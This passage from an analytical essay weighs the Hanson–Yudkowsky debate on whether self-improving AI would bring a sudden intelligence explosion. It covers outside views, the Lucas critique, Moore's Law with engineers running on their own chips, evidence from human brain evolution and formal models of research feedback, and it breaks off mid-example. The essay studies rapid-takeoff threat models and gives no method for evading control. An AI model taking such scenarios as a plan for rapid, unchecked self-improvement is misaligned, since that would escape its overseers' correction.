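Outside views have good experimental support in everyday planning. Yudkowsky describes studies in which people estimated when they would finish their Christmas shopping. The best predictor was when they had finished the year before. The more they pictured where and how they would shop, the more optimistic and less accurate their estimates became. People who run projects make the same mistake, and experienced outsiders who know few of the details often predict better than they do.

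In *The Weak Inside View*, from November 2008, Yudkowsky limited this lesson to cases with similar causes. If people understand every part of a problem precisely, they can do without past cases, as engineers did when they plotted the course of the first Moon rocket before its launch. When an event is both new and poorly understood, past cases may mislead, and nobody can calculate the result from the parts. He thought the best anyone can do then is to take the "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing "loose, qualitative conclusions" where the evidence points overwhelmingly one way.

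Yudkowsky accepted the same limit for his own theory. He could say that progress ought to speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time ought to halve. One reader complained that nobody can refute a prediction that has no date. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself.

Yudkowsky did not object to extending a steady trend a few years ahead while its causes stayed the same. Hanson's forecast went much further, and Yudkowsky wanted to know why the earlier transitions had happened, why they had been similar and whether the same causes were still at work. Without answers, he thought, nobody should be surprised if the pattern stopped. House prices, for example, had risen for years and then fallen without a great change in what determines them.

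### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky later compared his objection to an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting somewhat higher inflation. By the time Lucas wrote, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at once.

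The old relationship dated from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. If employers and workers expect prices to rise by 2% a year, they set wages accordingly. If prices then rise by 5%, employers earn more than they expected while wages lag behind, so they hire more people. But if the central bank allows 5% inflation every year, workers come to expect it and ask for matching raises. The extra hiring stops, and the inflation remains. In Yudkowsky's account, something like this happened when the Federal Reserve gave up on moderating inflation in order to lower unemployment, and the curve shifted as people changed their expectations.

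Lucas argued more broadly that a relationship between two totals can hold for years and still fail when policy changes, because people behave differently under the new policy. To predict a new policy's effect, economists need to model things that it leaves unchanged, such as what people want and what technology allows. They call these underlying models microfoundations. Yudkowsky proposed a similar approach to growth, which was to model how minds turn time, computing power and skill into better designs, and then ask what happens when the minds become faster, larger or better designed.

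The critique applies most directly to someone who expects the economy to keep doubling every 15 years after machines take over research. Hanson expected that trend to break, and used earlier breaks to estimate by how much. Farming and industry raised output in very different ways, yet by his figures both multiplied the growth rate many times over. His pattern held through that large change in what caused growth, but this is only weak evidence that it would hold through the next one. The evidence is weaker still if the next change alters the minds that do the inventing, which farming and industry left much as they were.

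### Moore's Law when the engineers speed up

Yudkowsky's favourite example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a fairly steady pace, often given as every 18 months. In 2001 he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts technology by extending such trends. Kurzweil had a graph showing a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all at the existing pace. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil replied on the spot that superintelligent machines would be what kept the trend going.

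Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect backwards. Chips improve because engineers work out how to improve them, so faster engineers should produce faster improvement. Suppose the engineers themselves run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second takes another 18 months of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only nine months pass for everyone else. The third takes four and a half months. On these assumptions, computing speed would become infinite after 36 months.

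Though he did not believe this forecast, he used it to argue that anyone who expects every doubling to keep taking 18 months must explain why the work would get harder at exactly the rate at which the engineers sped up.

He also considered a more extreme case, a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person. He argued that physics should allow this, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He found it hard to believe that engineers who thought that fast would still need 18 months to double the power of a chip.

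One reader of *The Weak Inside View* replied that chip designers already used more computing power for every new generation of chips just to keep the doubling time from getting longer, and that people who had bet on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had fared badly. Yudkowsky answered by extending the trend past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the power of a brain. If the trend held, chips would be only a hundred times faster ten years later, even though a human mind running at a million times normal speed could have done ten million years of thinking in that time. He said he did not know how to take the disagreement any further.

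The reader is right that better tools need not shorten the doubling time, because the remaining problems may be harder. But those tools helped engineers who still thought at human speed, so the tools' record is a poor guide to what engineers who think a million times as fast could do. However, Yudkowsky's million-fold figure applies only to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world, and chip-makers must also build factories and test the chips. His example makes a faster Moore's Law likely if such minds exist, but it does not show how much faster.

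A forecaster can also go wrong when the trend holds up, as the robotics researcher Hans Moravec did. In 1988 he estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and extended the trend in computing power to find when a supercomputer would match it. As Yudkowsky recalled in his debate with Hanson, this implied human-level AI by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than Moravec had predicted, but there was still no such AI, so he was wrong to assume that enough hardware would bring it.

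### Grouping AI with farming and industry

Hanson rejected the idea that growth rates were a superficial feature and causes a deep one. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post in his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that everyone reasons by ignoring some details, so the only question is which details matter for the purpose at hand. For example, we can ignore a hammer's colour when working out how hard it hits, but not when deciding whether it would look good on a wall. He thought humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar by the standards of growth economics.

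Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that most of the work of abstraction is choosing which details matter. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and weight determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. But a thin pin ten feet long has little volume or weight and would still be very awkward to pack. People see this problem by imagining trying to put the pin in the kit, and they use that understanding of cause and effect to decide that shape matters too. Similarly, grouping farming with self-improving AI requires a view about what makes growth speed up, which was the point in dispute.

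A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own main category, the "optimization process", was just as broad. Yudkowsky used it for anything that finds rare, useful designs among a vast number of useless ones, including both natural selection and a human engineer. Hanson's grouping also had a theory behind it. In a magazine article excerpted by Econlib (2008), he describes two opposing forces in every economic era. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, and speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas. This is a sensible reason to compare farming, industry and AI, but we can't tell from it how strong either force would be if the innovators were machines.

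Other people put AI in quite different groups:

| Who | Cases treated as similar | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Humans, farming, industry | A world economy that doubles in weeks |
| Kurzweil | Moore's Law | Computing power keeps growing at its old pace |
| A forum contributor | Past beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much, since none of those beliefs came true |
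| Yudkowsky, when pressed | The origin of life and of human minds | A larger break than farming or industry |

Yudkowsky saw no way to settle such disputes if each side insisted that its own outside view was the proper one. He suggested that outside views become less reliable when the new case differs more from the old cases than the old cases differ from one another. Self-improving AI resembles farming much less than this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. He admitted that people also disagree about causes, but thought they could at least check proposed causes against evidence and compare their simplicity.

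Yudkowsky also showed that a forecaster could easily find a historical curve of almost any shape. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power raises its rating by about the same number of points, so steady improvement requires exponentially more hardware. But better programs can make up for a great deal of hardware. Deep Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth as many operations per second. These two facts concern different kinds of investment, the first in hardware and the second in software. He thought it equally wrong to pick a favourite curve for AI or to count which shape turned up most often.

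Some comparisons may still be better than others. The group of failed prophecies includes beliefs that had nothing to do with machines or evidence, whereas farming and industry at least changed how much people could produce. Comparisons with different groups lead to different answers, which is a better reason to distrust exact figures from any one group than to ignore history.

### Output and the discovery of better designs

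In June 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph." He wanted to plot improvement in designs against the effort that went into finding them, rather than output against time. The same effort might produce similar improvements in future, but a machine that thinks much faster could supply that effort in far less time.

Hanson tried to test this theory, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record. He took Yudkowsky to mean that the most important innovations are those that change how designs arise. Natural selection and human culture should then have caused the largest jumps in growth, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells about 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals about 600 million years ago. Perhaps two matched innovations in the second group, but none matched natural selection or culture. Recent history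 did not fit the theory either. The arrival of humans had raised growth by about as much as farming and industry did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future innovation of this kind to cause a great acceleration if past ones had not.

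Yudkowsky had not meant his theory to make such predictions. In *Observing Optimization* he argued that population and output are poor measures of how fast useful designs appear. Suppose wolves live on a fixed supply of prey, and a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, and the same prey will then support about 9% fewer wolves, so the population will fall even though natural selection has produced a better hunter. Similarly, people have put much ingenuity into weapons, which if anything reduce the population.

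Biologists have also struggled to measure progress in the designs themselves. Yudkowsky cited George Williams, who argued in 1966 that the supposedly simple liver fluke has a far more complicated life than a frog. The fluke swims, burrows into a snail, multiplies there, changes form several times and ends up inside a sheep. Yudkowsky suggested timing how long a new trait takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He thought sexual reproduction had probably shortened that time. But he was unsure whether it should have led to more species or fewer, so he would not expect the fossils to show an obvious sign of the speedup.

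In another post, he imagined replacing the first few tons of primitive life with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of living things would fall to almost nothing and soon recover, but their designs would have advanced by billions of years. A graph of mass would show only a brief drop, even though this would be the most important event in the history of life.

Yudkowsky said farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. When Hanson raised it, Yudkowsky said it mattered because it could feed perhaps a hundred times as many people as before, and because its surpluses let some of them specialise. Farming had put many more minds to work on finding improvements, though poor nutrition may have made each of them slightly less effective.

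Output often lags behind invention, as it did with the steam engine. But the more Yudkowsky stressed how indirect the evidence was, the less he had to test his own theory against. Hanson hoped Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to some other data if not to the historical record, because otherwise he could not see how anyone could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on what he was using them to predict. Predicting the next doubling time would require a close fit to the data, while predicting that nobody will find fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first animals would not. This is a fair defence of easy predictions, but predicting whether an AI will go quickly from weak to dominant does not look easy.

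### Hanson's defence of tested ideas

Hanson thought people could invent new theories much too easily, so they should first try them on subjects with plenty of data. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in *Test Near, Apply Far*. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He believed they could, but advised anyone with doubts to test them on many similar short-term questions for which other methods had also made forecasts. Similarly, he thought physicists who propose a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of space should first try to find or make it nearby.

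Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed, and what ideas an observer could have tested in advance that would have helped to predict human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. His rule can therefore fail for the kind of unprecedented event they were discussing, though an observer with an untested theory might easily have done worse.

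Yudkowsky's stronger reply was that data support only the parts of a theory that affect its predictions. His example was a model from growth economics in which people create new ideas by combining three old ones. Ten ideas allow 120 combinations, and a hundred allow 161,700, so people soon have more possible ideas than they can explore. The model uses only this surplus to explain growth. Any other theory with a surplus of ideas would fit the growth figures equally well, so a good fit does not show that people invent things by combining ideas in threes. He thought the model might be good economics, but a forecast about AI depends on how minds find ideas, and we can learn little about that from the evidence for the model.

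Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson applied his standard evenly. Hanson's 1998 model of an economy with machine workers included none that were faster than humans, and Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson saw this as a matter of degree. He had started from one of the simplest standard models, in which productivity rises with practice. Labour in such models is usually a single quantity that covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think.

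Yudkowsky objected that more researchers and more time are not interchangeable. Nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred could do in a century. Each generation of scientists builds on the best work of the last, so extra time helps more than extra people. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number, so growth economics did not rule out what Yudkowsky wanted to study.

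In reply to a draft of the 2013 paper, Hanson said that leaving faster or better minds out of a model did not mean he thought their effects were negligible. Yudkowsky accepted that all models leave things out, but thought this omission would predictably make the forecasts too low. Hanson's standard is a good reason to put less trust in a new theory of self-improvement, but not to assume that the speed or quality of minds makes no difference.

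### A forecast in weeks

Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's forecast was too exact. He did not think anyone could know that the next growth mode would have a doubling time between a month and a year. The 2008 post, which he quotes in the same section, gives a range of a week to a month, and Hanson's estimates from the same history ran from about a week to four years. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument, but the spread of Hanson's estimates supports him here.

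The exact figure is even harder to justify when applied to different causes. Yudkowsky imagined that the next great innovation might be a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points. He could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. But he saw no reason to predict a doubling time of one month both for these drugs and for a superintelligent machine that rewrote its own code. That estimate had to be much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for the machine.

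Hanson replied that his forecast was unconditional: he was estimating the effect of the next big innovation without knowing what it would be, and had never said that all candidates would have the same effect. Neither of them had claimed that fully self-improving AI would come next, so their forecasts did not necessarily conflict. Hanson's reply is a good answer for someone who knows nothing about the cause of the next transition. But an unconditional forecast should change as people learn more, just as someone who knows the average temperature for January should still look at tomorrow's weather map. Once the question is about AI, evidence about AI should count for more than the average of past transitions.

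### Without the growth curve

If we set Hanson's curve aside, we lose his forecast that the economy will double in weeks, but that doesn't justify forecasting anything faster. The next transition could also be slower than he expected, or it might not happen.

By 2013 Yudkowsky readily conceded that his model made only "vague qualitative predictions". He still thought that Hanson's estimates were far too low, because faster, larger and better-designed minds would all speed up growth. These two positions are in tension. Hanson already expected growth to become 60 to 250 times as fast, so a vague prediction that progress will speed up fits his forecast as well as it fits foom. To call Hanson's figure too low, Yudkowsky needs at least a rough idea of the right one. He could base it on his million-fold increase in thinking speed, but someone would first have to build minds that fast, and their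 results would depend on how often they had to wait for experiments and equipment.

Hanson made a related objection in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, after Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product before investors put in a million dollars. In nearly all of the models, demand grows either so slowly that the investors lose most of their money or so quickly that they make billions. Even a 0.1% chance of making five billion dollars is worth five million on average, so the investment looks excellent. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, so the number of models that predict explosive growth is no guide to how often it happens.

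He applied the same reasoning to AI. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth with rare jumps, as Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed at the end of their debate. A model with only two factors that reinforce each other and no diminishing returns can easily produce runaway growth. A real foom would require feedback much stronger than everything that slows it down.

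Hanson and Yudkowsky did not agree on how much growth a foom would involve. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI's capacity would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (over sixty doublings) in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then to improve between a hundredfold and a million-fold before it could build molecular machines, and to improve further after that. Objections to growth curves do not show which of these timescales is more likely. Yudkowsky's case for foom rests on other evidence, mainly how evolution improved the brains of human ancestors and how much people have since achieved without further improvements to their brains.

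## What history with unchanged human brains shows about returns to intelligence

The positive half of Yudkowsky's case starts from the fact that the people who domesticated wheat and the people who built steam engines had much the same brains. He wrote in 2013 that every technology in known history had come from brains of around 1,250 cubic centimetres, with the same main parts and much the same wiring. People used what they learned to grow more food, build better tools and teach their children, but nobody could use it to get a larger or faster brain. An AI could also use what it learned to improve its own mind, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be "sharply above" that of farming and industry. Whether he is right depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra problem-solving or output comes from better, faster or larger minds.

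### The protected level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a June 2008 post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky separates the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. In natural selection, organisms vary and those with more useful traits leave more descendants. This simple procedure has produced cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but cats do nothing to change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky uses the term "protected level" for the part of a system that does the improving but does not itself change, which in the history of technology is the human brain.

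An improvement sometimes changes the process that produced it. Sexual reproduction let natural selection combine useful genes from two parents, and writing and science changed how people build on one another's work. But Yudkowsky thought that writing and science had only a shallow effect on the brain. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs using new evidence, could not rebuild his brain to follow it.

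A later post divides the chain from the brain to the finished product into five levels. Yudkowsky's account of the last ten thousand years or so runs roughly as follows:

| Level | Example | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| What builds the mind | Natural selection | Hardly at all |
| How the mind works | Brain circuitry | Hardly at all |
| Knowledge of how to find things out | Mathematics, science | Grew, with some large leaps |
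| Knowledge of the world | How gravity works | Grew roughly exponentially |
| Practical results | A bridge | Grew exponentially, and faster in later eras |

In a self-improving AI, work at the bottom of the table would change the top. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, like writing a chess program. But if the AI uses the old method for its own memories, it can switch to the new one and start its next job with a better mind.

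People often told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself. He answered that using farming to feed more inventors differs from rewriting one's own code, and that people need to accept this difference before they can argue about whether the effects would be similar. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the effect of rewriting the code would be.

Human brains have not stayed perfectly constant. Hawks and others (2007) shocked Yudkowsky with molecular evidence that human genes may have changed a hundred times as fast since farming began as before. Much of that change may have helped people digest milk and wheat or live at different latitudes. The economic historian Gregory Clark has suggested that conscientious merchants and shopkeepers had more children than others, so natural selection slightly favoured industrious habits before the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky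 replied that even if this is true, it amounts to adjusting a few settings and is nothing like the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design shows what could change once the protected level is open to improvement. In the simple version, chip speed doubles after every 18 months of thinking, and the series of ever-shorter doublings ends at 36 months because the engineers have to finish each one before they get any faster. If they move to better chips continuously, they gain speed from the first day. Let *y* be the months of thinking they have done so far. Then

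months of thinking per calendar month = 2^(*y*/18)

and the time needed for an unlimited amount of thinking is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. The first doubling takes 13 months, the second 6.5 and the third a little over three.

Yudkowsky's version in the debate also assumes that robots' hands and sensors speed up along with the chips, that the customers and investors run on chips too, and that physical limits are still far away. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He drew only the qualitative conclusion that research should go much faster if researchers could use its results to speed themselves up. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much, because he thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and would not want to wait for new chip factories.

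One objection was that chip engineers already use computers, so the loop already exists. Yudkowsky compared this to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond. The bond pays him $500 a year, which he spends. His income rises once, to $100,500, and then stays there. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest.

To tell the two situations apart, he imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 working with only computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked. He guessed that chips would then double in speed every 19 or 17 months, respectively, instead of every 18, though he admitted that he did not work at Intel and could be wrong. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings faster, they would work 64 times as fast, and even a problem that took ten years of thinking to solve would delay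 them by only about eight weeks.

Hanson complained that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. A small change to the example also illustrates his point that factors can speed one another up without making growth accelerate. Progress speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as much thinking as the one before. If each requires 50% more, the doublings take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the series ends after six years instead of three. If each requires three times as much, they take 18, 27 and 40.5 months, so progress slows down even though the engineers keep getting faster.

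The record of ordinary engineers provides some evidence about which case applies. According to Yudkowsky, Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. If that spending is a fair measure of the thinking required, the work for each doubling grew, but by less than a factor of two. The doublings would then get shorter for engineers running on their own chips, though not as quickly as in his example. So history with unchanged brains provides some evidence about faster minds, because it shows how much ordinary thinking a problem takes, but we can't learn from it how much less thinking a better-designed mind would need.

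### Hanson's test and Yudkowsky's account of farming

Hanson checked Yudkowsky's theory against past growth and found that the largest accelerations did not match changes to the improving process, such as writing and science. He thought it more plausible that farming had led to writing than the reverse.

His own explanations rely on growth in knowledge and population, and need no change in how people think. He suggested that people gradually learned more about managing plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place instead of wandering. He credited industry to networks of specialists, which could not form until the farming economy was large and dense enough.

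Yudkowsky replied with a five-step sequence. Evolution gave people language, long-range planning and a general understanding of cause and effect. Some people noticed that sown seeds grow, realised this could be useful six months later, and told their friends and children. In some regions, well-fed foragers gave way to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. As farming improved, tax collectors took the surplus, which paid for governments, cities and specialised professions. People in the cities then invented writing.

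In this account, Yudkowsky accepts that farming came before writing. But he holds that the discovery of sowing did not directly change how people solve problems, and that farming mattered only because it supported more brains and specialists.

Hanson saw this as a retreat from Yudkowsky's earlier claim that after a change to the improving process, "everything proceeds faster from there". The mismatch is a serious problem for using past accelerations to support Yudkowsky's theory, but less of a problem for the theory's central claim, because neither writing nor science altered the brain. If they did little for growth, that may only mean that teaching people new methods helps much less than giving them better minds would.

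The arrival of humans is the only case in Hanson's series that involved a change in brains on the human line, and by his figures it raised growth about as much as farming and industry did. This counts against Yudkowsky, who might have been expected to predict a much larger jump. But Hanson said he did not know enough about the first humans to say what caused their growth. His foraging era also spans two million years in which brains were still getting larger, so its average growth rate mixes the effects of better brains and accumulated skills.

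Hanson added that a machine could be fully able to change its own design without knowing how to improve it. Yudkowsky gave examples of this. A compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, can be applied to its own code. This might make the compiler 50% faster, but a second pass gains nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program, improved some of its own rules of thumb and used those to improve a few others, then ran out of useful changes. Access to the protected level is therefore not enough for rapid growth. The improvements also have to lead to more improvements, and no one in the history of farming and industry could try this with a brain.

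### What evolution got from better brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the period when brains did change. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took another 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, evolution should have slowed drastically.

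He accepts that named fossils do not mark equal steps in intelligence. He relies more on the overall pattern, in which brain size rises at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and on signs of better thinking such as tools, campfires and throats suited to speech. Natural selection has no foresight and works through small random changes. He argues that if this process kept producing worthwhile improvements, an intelligent designer should find them too.

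Brain size is an awkward measure of intelligence, however. Organs can grow or shrink quickly under strong selection, so Yudkowsky thinks that if a fourfold enlargement could turn *Australopithecus* into a human, it would have happened much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. The growth in size is mainly evidence about whether the benefits of additional thinking outweighed its drawbacks.

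The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking brought little benefit, the body would use the spare energy for something else, such as the immune system, and the brain would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Better wiring must have made each additional bit of brain more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to install so many lamps that they spend more on lighting, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The growth shows that larger brains were increasingly worth having for survival and reproduction, but Yudkowsky, in *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper, warned readers not to treat it as direct evidence of how intelligence increases with brain size.

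Other facts about brain size are hard to interpret:

- Larger heads make childbirth more difficult, which could have stopped brains from growing even if a larger brain would have been much cleverer.
- Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the limit on head size was probably not absolute, and selection for sheer size seems to have weakened recently.
- Among living people, brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, but good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could improve both.
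- The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than most scientists, without a brain even twice the usual size.

Hanson objected that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from sufficient to rule out diminishing returns, and asked whether any published research did. Yudkowsky did not know of any. He answered that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger among human ancestors, but not a thousand times stronger, which he considered good enough for his purposes.

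The strength of selection matters because it is the effort in this comparison. If evolution worked much harder on brains in the last two million years, steady progress could conceal the fact that each improvement was getting harder. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did become more focused on brains, as people increasingly competed by outwitting one another. But he uses a result from population genetics to argue that the returns cannot have fallen far. If a mutation gives its bearers an advantage of *s* in a population of *N*, then

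chance that it spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 770 generations to do so. At a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations, or 190,000 years at 25 years per generation. If improvements to the brain had kept losing value at that rate, evolution would have almost stopped producing them.

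The formula, though, counts descendants rather than problems solved. If people chose the cleverest available partner, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival could have had many more children, and mutations that added very little to intelligence would have spread quickly. Yudkowsky agrees that this kind of sexual selection would make the evidence less relevant to AI, since a machine gets no extra reward for being slightly better than another machine at a research problem.

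A very unlikely development could also look easy in hindsight, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, uses the example of many people who each have five hours to pick five locks. Every lock takes far longer than five hours on average, and some take much longer than others. The few people who succeed will typically have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, whatever its difficulty, because anyone who got stuck on one ran out of time. By the same reasoning, if the evolution of intelligence included several very unlikely steps, we should expect them to be spread across the billions of years of life on Earth. The few million years between apelike ancestors and humans are so short that they probably don't include one.

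All of this makes it improbable that brains became drastically harder to improve on the way from apes to humans, but it is much weaker evidence about improvement beyond the human level. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above that level, especially as people are so bad at some simple tasks, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads, which most cannot do. But he concedes that designers who use insight could face diminishing returns even though natural selection did not.

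### How much credit belongs to shared knowledge

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have reached the Moon, but doing so took the combined knowledge of many people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and other researchers who study cumulative culture, the build-up of skills and knowledge over many generations, credit much of human success to what people learn from one another. If they are right, comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees greatly exaggerates what a better brain can do by itself.

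Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection in his 2013 paper. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell one another what they have learned. The more of humans' advantage we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to better brains. The ability to pass on knowledge may also be a threshold that a species crosses only once. In that case, human ancestors gained enormously from a modest improvement in their brains, but an AI that improved its own mind by the same amount would gain much less, because people have already crossed the threshold.

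To see how this could work, suppose that a society's achievements depend on the largest body of thinking it can combine. A thousand people who each share 1% of their thinking have the equivalent of ten minds working together, which is more than a hundred million people have if they share nothing and each work alone. But if the thousand share everything, they have only a thousand minds' worth, while a hundred million who share 1% have a million. Going from no sharing to a little therefore makes a large difference, but perfect sharing cannot make up for small numbers. Yudkowsky describes this possibility himself, though he notes that it depends on the assumptions.

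He has two main replies. One is that knowledge and brains depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from brain to brain, he doubts they would understand linear algebra in a million years. The other is that people may be barely past the threshold. They cannot copy a skill into someone else's head or make a thousand copies of Einstein, as AIs might be able to. The printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be odd if all the benefits of communication came at once.

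The printing press supports the idea that better communication still brings benefits, but it doesn't show that better brains do, since readers of printed books had the same brains as readers of manuscripts. An AI could benefit greatly from copying and sharing without being cleverer than a person. Cumulative culture therefore weakens the comparison with chimpanzees as a measure of returns to intelligence. It does not show that the returns are low, because human ancestors needed better brains before they could accumulate much knowledge.

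The same kind of brain can also produce very different results. A well-nourished child is likely to think better than one who has grown up hungry and ill. Reading lets people learn what strangers have discovered, and written arithmetic lets them finish calculations too long to hold in memory. As food, schooling and literacy improved, the average mind probably became more capable, although its basic design stayed the same.

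Some of the growth of the industrial era may therefore have come from better-functioning minds. This share would be hard to measure from growth figures, because educated, healthy people produce more, but richer countries can also afford more schools and food. Improvements from food and schooling are limited in ways that an AI's might not be. Once children have enough to eat, more food does not make them cleverer, and every new generation has to learn to read. Yudkowsky counts those years of schooling as repeated work that a machine could avoid by copying what another machine had learned.

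### More minds and better minds

Yudkowsky thinks that adding more minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves.

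The game is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of the voters could contribute little at that level, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in a later note that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions. Kasparov's advantage came from training as well as talent. The game shows that adding players is a poor substitute for skill in chess, but everyone involved had a human brain, so it does not show what a better kind of brain could do.

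World growth has the same limitation on a much larger scale. The history of farming tells us something about what happens when there are a hundred times as many people, and the history of industry tells us something about the value of accumulated knowledge. To see why neither reveals the returns to better minds, suppose that

new ideas per year = *c* × people × knowledge × *q*^*r*

where *c* is a constant, *q* is the quality of people's minds compared with a typical human's, and *r* measures how much quality matters. For as long as everyone has a human brain, *q* stays at about 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A world in which *r* is 0.1 and a world in which *r* is 10 would therefore have had the same agricultural revolution, the same Industrial Revolution and the same growth rate in between.

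The two worlds would differ only once someone built a mind of twice the quality. That mind would find about 7% more ideas than a person in the first world and about a thousand times as many in the second. The growth record therefore can't establish Hanson's view that the returns to better minds are modest or Yudkowsky's view that they are large. To estimate *r*, researchers need cases where the minds themselves differed, and AI systems now provide many more such cases than fossils do.

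## Measuring the feedback loop directly

Later writers on intelligence explosions mostly leave the growth modes aside and ask how much faster AI research goes as AI does more of it. Bostrom took this approach in *Superintelligence*. The book opens with Hanson's doubling times, but its account of takeoff relies on a formula that needs no economic history:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

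Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort makes the system improve twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but only half as fast if recalcitrance quadruples. At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. Once the system does most of the work, every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort that goes into the next one.

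The formula does not specify how quickly recalcitrance rises, and much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about that rate. Economists use a more specific version of the formula that they can compare with data.

### When AI does the research

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on a given set of computers, and let *R* be the effort that goes into improving it. Then

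d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*c*

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves. If the power *c* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower *c* means that they partly repeat one another's work. The power *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^*c* / *A*^*b*. In Bostrom's terms, *R*^*c* is the optimization power and *A*^*b* is the resistance to each further percentage gain. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe technology in general.

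When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and equip them. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the AI's efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*c*−*b*). Progress accelerates if *c* is greater than *b*, that is, if *r* = *c*/*b* exceeds 1. Garfinkel fitted an equation of the same form to ancient population figures.

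Suppose that *c* is 1 and that efficiency first doubles in 12 months:

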